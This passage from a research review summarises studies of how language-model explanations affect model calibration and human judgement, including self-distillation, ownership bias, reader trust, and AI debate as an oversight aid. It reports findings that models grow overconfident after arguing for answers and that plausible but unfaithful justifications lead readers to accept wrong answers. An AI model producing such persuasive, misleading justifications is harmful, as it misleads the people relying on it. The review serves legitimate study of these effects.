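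The last column shows the best score reached during training on each competition, which overstates the method's gain. After a fixed 100 steps, the gain was substantial only for the smallest model.

Much of the gain may not come from the solution. Zhao and colleagues turned the student's reasoning mode off during training and left the teacher's on. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, used the same setup with the same three models, and average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When the teacher didn't have the solution, accuracy still rose to 55.4%. When both student and teacher had reasoning mode on, so the solution was the main difference between them, accuracy fell to 50.7%.

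The effect also varies by model. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), giving the teacher the same information harms models trained to reason at length but helps those trained mainly to follow instructions. Li and colleagues' results mostly agree. With student responses of up to 1,024 tokens, self-distillation lowered the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B by 4.7 points and raised the instruction version by 1.3. For Qwen3-4B, the changes were −9.6 and +1.5. The exception is Qwen3-1.7B, which gained 1.3 points even though they also trained it in its reasoning mode.

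One proposed reason is that the teacher, knowing the solution, discourages the student from checking and correcting its work. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) credits this finding to Kaur and colleagues. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), moving the student towards the teacher reduced its exploration without making it more accurate. Moving it away didn't help either, because the student became long-winded.

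The variety of questions also matters. Kim and colleagues found that a related form of self-distillation lowered their 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 by about 40%, although earlier work with the same method had reported large gains in chemistry. The chemistry work used only six types of question, the same ones in training and testing. A confident, direct style works well when a model has practised the type of question, but it has more need to notice when an approach is failing on unfamiliar maths problems.

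### Whether the visible answer has to be right

Showing the teacher only the final answer is the closest match to labelling an option. Li and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of help, using five models and two limits on the length of the student's responses. The table gives the change in average accuracy on competition maths, in percentage points.

| What the teacher saw | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
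|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to a different problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

Showing the teacher only the answer did more harm than showing it the solution to an unrelated problem. The researchers then gave the teacher wrong answers to problems with whole-number answers. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to between 40.8% and 42.2% with wrong ones. The reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to between 56.9% and 58.9% with wrong ones. The students were therefore not learning how to reach the answer the teacher had seen. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), which also tried solutions to other problems, similarly concludes that some of the effect comes from how extra text changes the teacher's behaviour.

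The correctness of what the teacher sees matters little, even when it is a complete line of reasoning. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a larger model's reasoning, which ended in either a right or a wrong answer. On text problems, the student gained 1.95 points with either kind. On problems with images, it gained 3.69 points with correct reasoning and 2.98 with incorrect. Training the model to directly copy the larger model's correct reasoning lowered its accuracy on text problems by 5.65 points.

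Radevski and colleagues traced this to how little of the training depends on the final answer. When they changed only the final answer in the larger model's reasoning, the teacher's influence on the student barely changed. The student's own final answer made up at most 2.3% of its tokens, and 69% of its responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. The incorrect reasoning also came from problems that the larger model had solved on another attempt, so much of it was probably sound until a late mistake. Reasoning that goes wrong from the start, such as an argument that metal spoons get colder overnight, might work much worse.

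## How justifications affect the confidence of models and readers

A justification can make both the model that writes it and the people who read it more confident in an answer without changing the answer. This extra confidence is useful only if it applies mainly to right answers.

### Model confidence after reasoning

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models (7 to 11 billion parameters) with and without reasoning on more than 15,000 MMLU questions. They asked each model for only the letter of its answer in one condition, and for at least three steps of reasoning followed by the letter in the other. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter it chose.

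All seven models were more confident after reasoning. They were also more accurate, which would justify some of the increase, but their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since the models were already more confident in their right answers. Confidence in wrong answers also rose on subjects such as history, where reasoning barely changed accuracy or lowered it.

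Expected calibration error measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 points. The error is the average gap across groups, weighted by their size. The table gives it in points, first for all questions and then for those the model answered the same way with both prompts.

| Model | All questions, letter only | All questions, reasoning first | Same answer, letter only | Same answer, reasoning first |
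|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 28 | 6 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11 | 29 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 38 | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 24 | 17 | 19 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 22 | 30 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Accuracy is the same when the answers are the same, so the increases in the last column come entirely from changes in confidence. These increases are large for the Llama models and only two points for GPT-4o. Across all questions, reasoning slightly improved the calibration of both GPT models, probably because it made them more accurate.

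This is probably because the two probabilities measure different things. Without reasoning, the probability of the letter is p(A|Q). After reasoning, it is p(A|Q,E), which depends on how well the letter fits the explanation the model has just written. Suppose again that 90 of a model's 100 explanations for the spoon question lead to B and 10 lead to A. When the model writes one of those 10, it may give A a probability of 99%, even though it would usually have chosen B. Most of its uncertainty is about which explanation it will write, and the probability after a single explanation leaves that out. Sampling many chains of thought and counting their answers includes it.

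A model's confidence after reasoning still carries some information about whether its answer is correct. In one example, a model reasoned that telling a two-year-old to get out and never come back was not morally wrong. It gave its wrong answer a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. But confidence can also rise when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. In another example, a model had to choose which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that all four were symptoms but still chose the right answer, with about 10 points more confidence than when it answered directly.

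These models reasoned before they answered, so the study isn't direct evidence about the effects of explaining a fixed answer. It does show that when a model gives its chosen letter a high probability after a confident chain of thought, that probability is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model may be more confident in an answer simply because the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models an MMLU question with an answer, then asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. The researchers tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of the answers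 attributed to it.

The table shows how many points more confident the models were when the answer appeared to be theirs.

| How the model expressed confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of judging the answer true | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. For the open models, the total averaged between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, depending on the measure, and between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own.

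Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident, since otherwise it would have given a different one. They contrast this with the tendency to agree with users, which should have had the opposite effect. But the user's message only listed the answer under the question without endorsing it, so the model had little to agree with. When asking for a percentage, the researchers also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the gap.

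Their remedy is to present the model's answer as if it came from the user before asking for a confidence rating. This improved calibration, but because three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong, lowering confidence in every answer would also have improved it. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the remedy helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Although this finding did not involve explanations, it matters for answer-first responses, in which the model gives an answer and then defends it. It fits the earlier result that models often reject their own false claims when asked about them in a new session. A model's confidence in an answer it has just defended is therefore probably too high, and asking again in a fresh prompt should give a better estimate.

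### Readers shown a justification

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to answer-conditioned explanations. They generated these by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, giving it the right answer in half the prompts and the wrong answer in the rest. Then 308 people answered two-option factual questions with the AI's response in view. The table covers AI responses that didn't include links to sources.

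| Measure | Right answer alone | Right answer, explained | Wrong answer alone | Wrong answer, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Likely to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both, but more for right answers, so average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%.

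People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, so their ratings couldn't be used to tell which answers were right. Explanations also made people much less likely to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong and a question might have exposed the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. This is encouraging, but the result comes from three questions, and the contradictions were easy to spot.

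Links to sources also helped, lowering agreement with unexplained wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. When the wrong answers came with an explanation, the links lowered agreement less, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

### One-sided and two-sided justifications

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether readers judge an AI's answers more accurately when they see arguments both for and against them. They recruited high-school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each person judged an AI's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve and paid a bonus for each correct judgement.

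DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers and the reasoning that led to them. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the justifications afterwards. The researchers' own measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
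| Justification for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

One can also use the paper's precision and recall figures to calculate the share of wrong answers that participants accepted. With no explanation, participants accepted 60.9% of the right answers, and 53.3% of the answers they accepted were right. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, they therefore accepted about 114 (60.9 / 0.533), of which about 53 were wrong. The same calculation gives about 58% for one-sided justifications and 47% for arguments on both sides.

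In Palod and colleagues' study, a one-sided justification made participants somewhat more accurate, because it increased acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 4. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative". Participants were as accurate when they saw the full reasoning as when they saw arguments on both sides, but the full reasoning led them to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm acting on a wrong answer would do.

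The false trust rate can also be misleading. It was highest among participants who saw only the answer, even though they accepted fewer wrong answers than participants who saw a one-sided justification. They also accepted fewer right answers, so wrong ones made up a larger share of the answers they accepted.

Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The gap between one-sided justifications and no explanation is about four judgements, and even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. The study is suggestive evidence that adding counterarguments makes readers more cautious, and weak evidence that one-sided justifications make them accept more errors.

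By the Bayesian calculation in the first section, a reader who starts out 50% confident in an answer and accepts it after reading a one-sided justification should be only about 56% confident that it is right. If the reader accepts it after reading arguments on both sides, that confidence should be about 59%.

Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided justifications had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the justifications, so they couldn't have been an account of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers. Readers therefore found explanations plausible when there was little reason to think them faithful.

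### What explanations leave out

A model often has useful information about its own reliability that its explanations don't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 gave to their chosen answers on MMLU questions. They then prompted each model to explain its choice and asked people who saw the explanation to estimate the chance that the answer was right.

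The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 75%. People's estimates scored 59% for GPT-3.5 and 60% for PaLM 2, not far above guessing. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they had to rely mainly on the explanation. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were also less confident when an explanation opened with "I am not sure" than when it opened with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where such phrases matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a confident tone isn't harmful if the model uses it only when it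 has grounds for confidence.

Those probabilities came from the models' direct answers, before they wrote any explanation. Given what Fu and colleagues found, a developer who wants to match an explanation's tone to the model's confidence should be wary of measuring that confidence after the model has argued for its answer.

### Arguments for competing answers

If a one-sided justification is hard to judge, a reader might do better with one argument for each option. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with arguments written by people. The questions covered passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Fourteen experienced writers read the passages and argued for either the right option or a tempting wrong one, with quotations as evidence. They earned a bonus each time a reader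 picked their option.

The 194 readers had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the whole passage. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the quotations for both options, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. The researchers selected the wrong options in three ways and report accuracy separately for each group of questions.

| How readers had been tempted by the wrong option | Passage only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
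|---|---|---|---|
| When short of time | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| After reading the whole passage | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| In both cases | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations helped readers, but adding arguments didn't. Accuracy was slightly lower with arguments in every group. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of respondents said they mistrusted the arguments and had ignored them. Readers were slightly more likely to choose an option with a longer argument, although arguments for right and wrong options didn't differ in length.

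Parrish and colleagues caution that the time limit made the task artificial. They also note that the writers worked independently, so neither could point out flaws in the other's argument. Their result is evidence against simply placing two confident arguments side by side, but not against debate in general.

Later experiments with longer debates have had better results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Each copy had three turns and could respond to earlier rounds. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions from the reader, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison probably overstates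 the advantage of debate somewhat, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

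The results are less clear when the judge is another model. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Their review of earlier work also suggests that debate helps most when the debaters can consult a text that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate hasn't consistently worked better than having the judge answer directly. GPT-3.5 detected its own errors better after justifying every option, but it was checking an answer it had already given.

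### Wrong reasons for right answers

A developer could also have a model check explanations before anyone reads or trains on them. This would be most useful when the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, because a filter like STaR's, which checks only the final answer, would keep the explanation.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models answer questions correctly but give wrong explanations, without hinting that anything was wrong. In their example, the answer to 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. Each model then saw its own response in a separate prompt and judged whether the response gave the correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning.

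On average, the models said yes 79% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o said yes every time, GPT-5.2 83% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 67% and GPT-5 only 47%. The models therefore flagged most of the explanations as flawed, but these figures are hard to interpret as detection rates. "Yes" was always the expected reply, so a model inclined to say yes would have scored well without finding any flaws. Nobody checked every explanation independently, so GPT-5 may have missed real errors or may have written explanations that weren't wrong enough to flag.

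The models did much worse when the explanation was meant to be incomplete, recognising it as such only 46% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may have been correct judgements. The prompt defined an incomplete explanation as one that doesn't let an expert determine the answer. In its example, the question is which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. That is enough to determine the answer, because it rules out the other three options. This problem is common in multiple choice, since an explanation can eliminate the wrong options without directly proving the right one.

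Agreement between what a model writes and how it judges is not a sign of reliability either. Mancoridis and Hitzig scored each model on 12 tests of this agreement and compared the scores with how often the model repeated medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy on a medical exam. The pattern held only between models, and with so few of them it may not generalise. But it is a reason to check a model's explanation with something other than that model, such as a different model or a trusted source.
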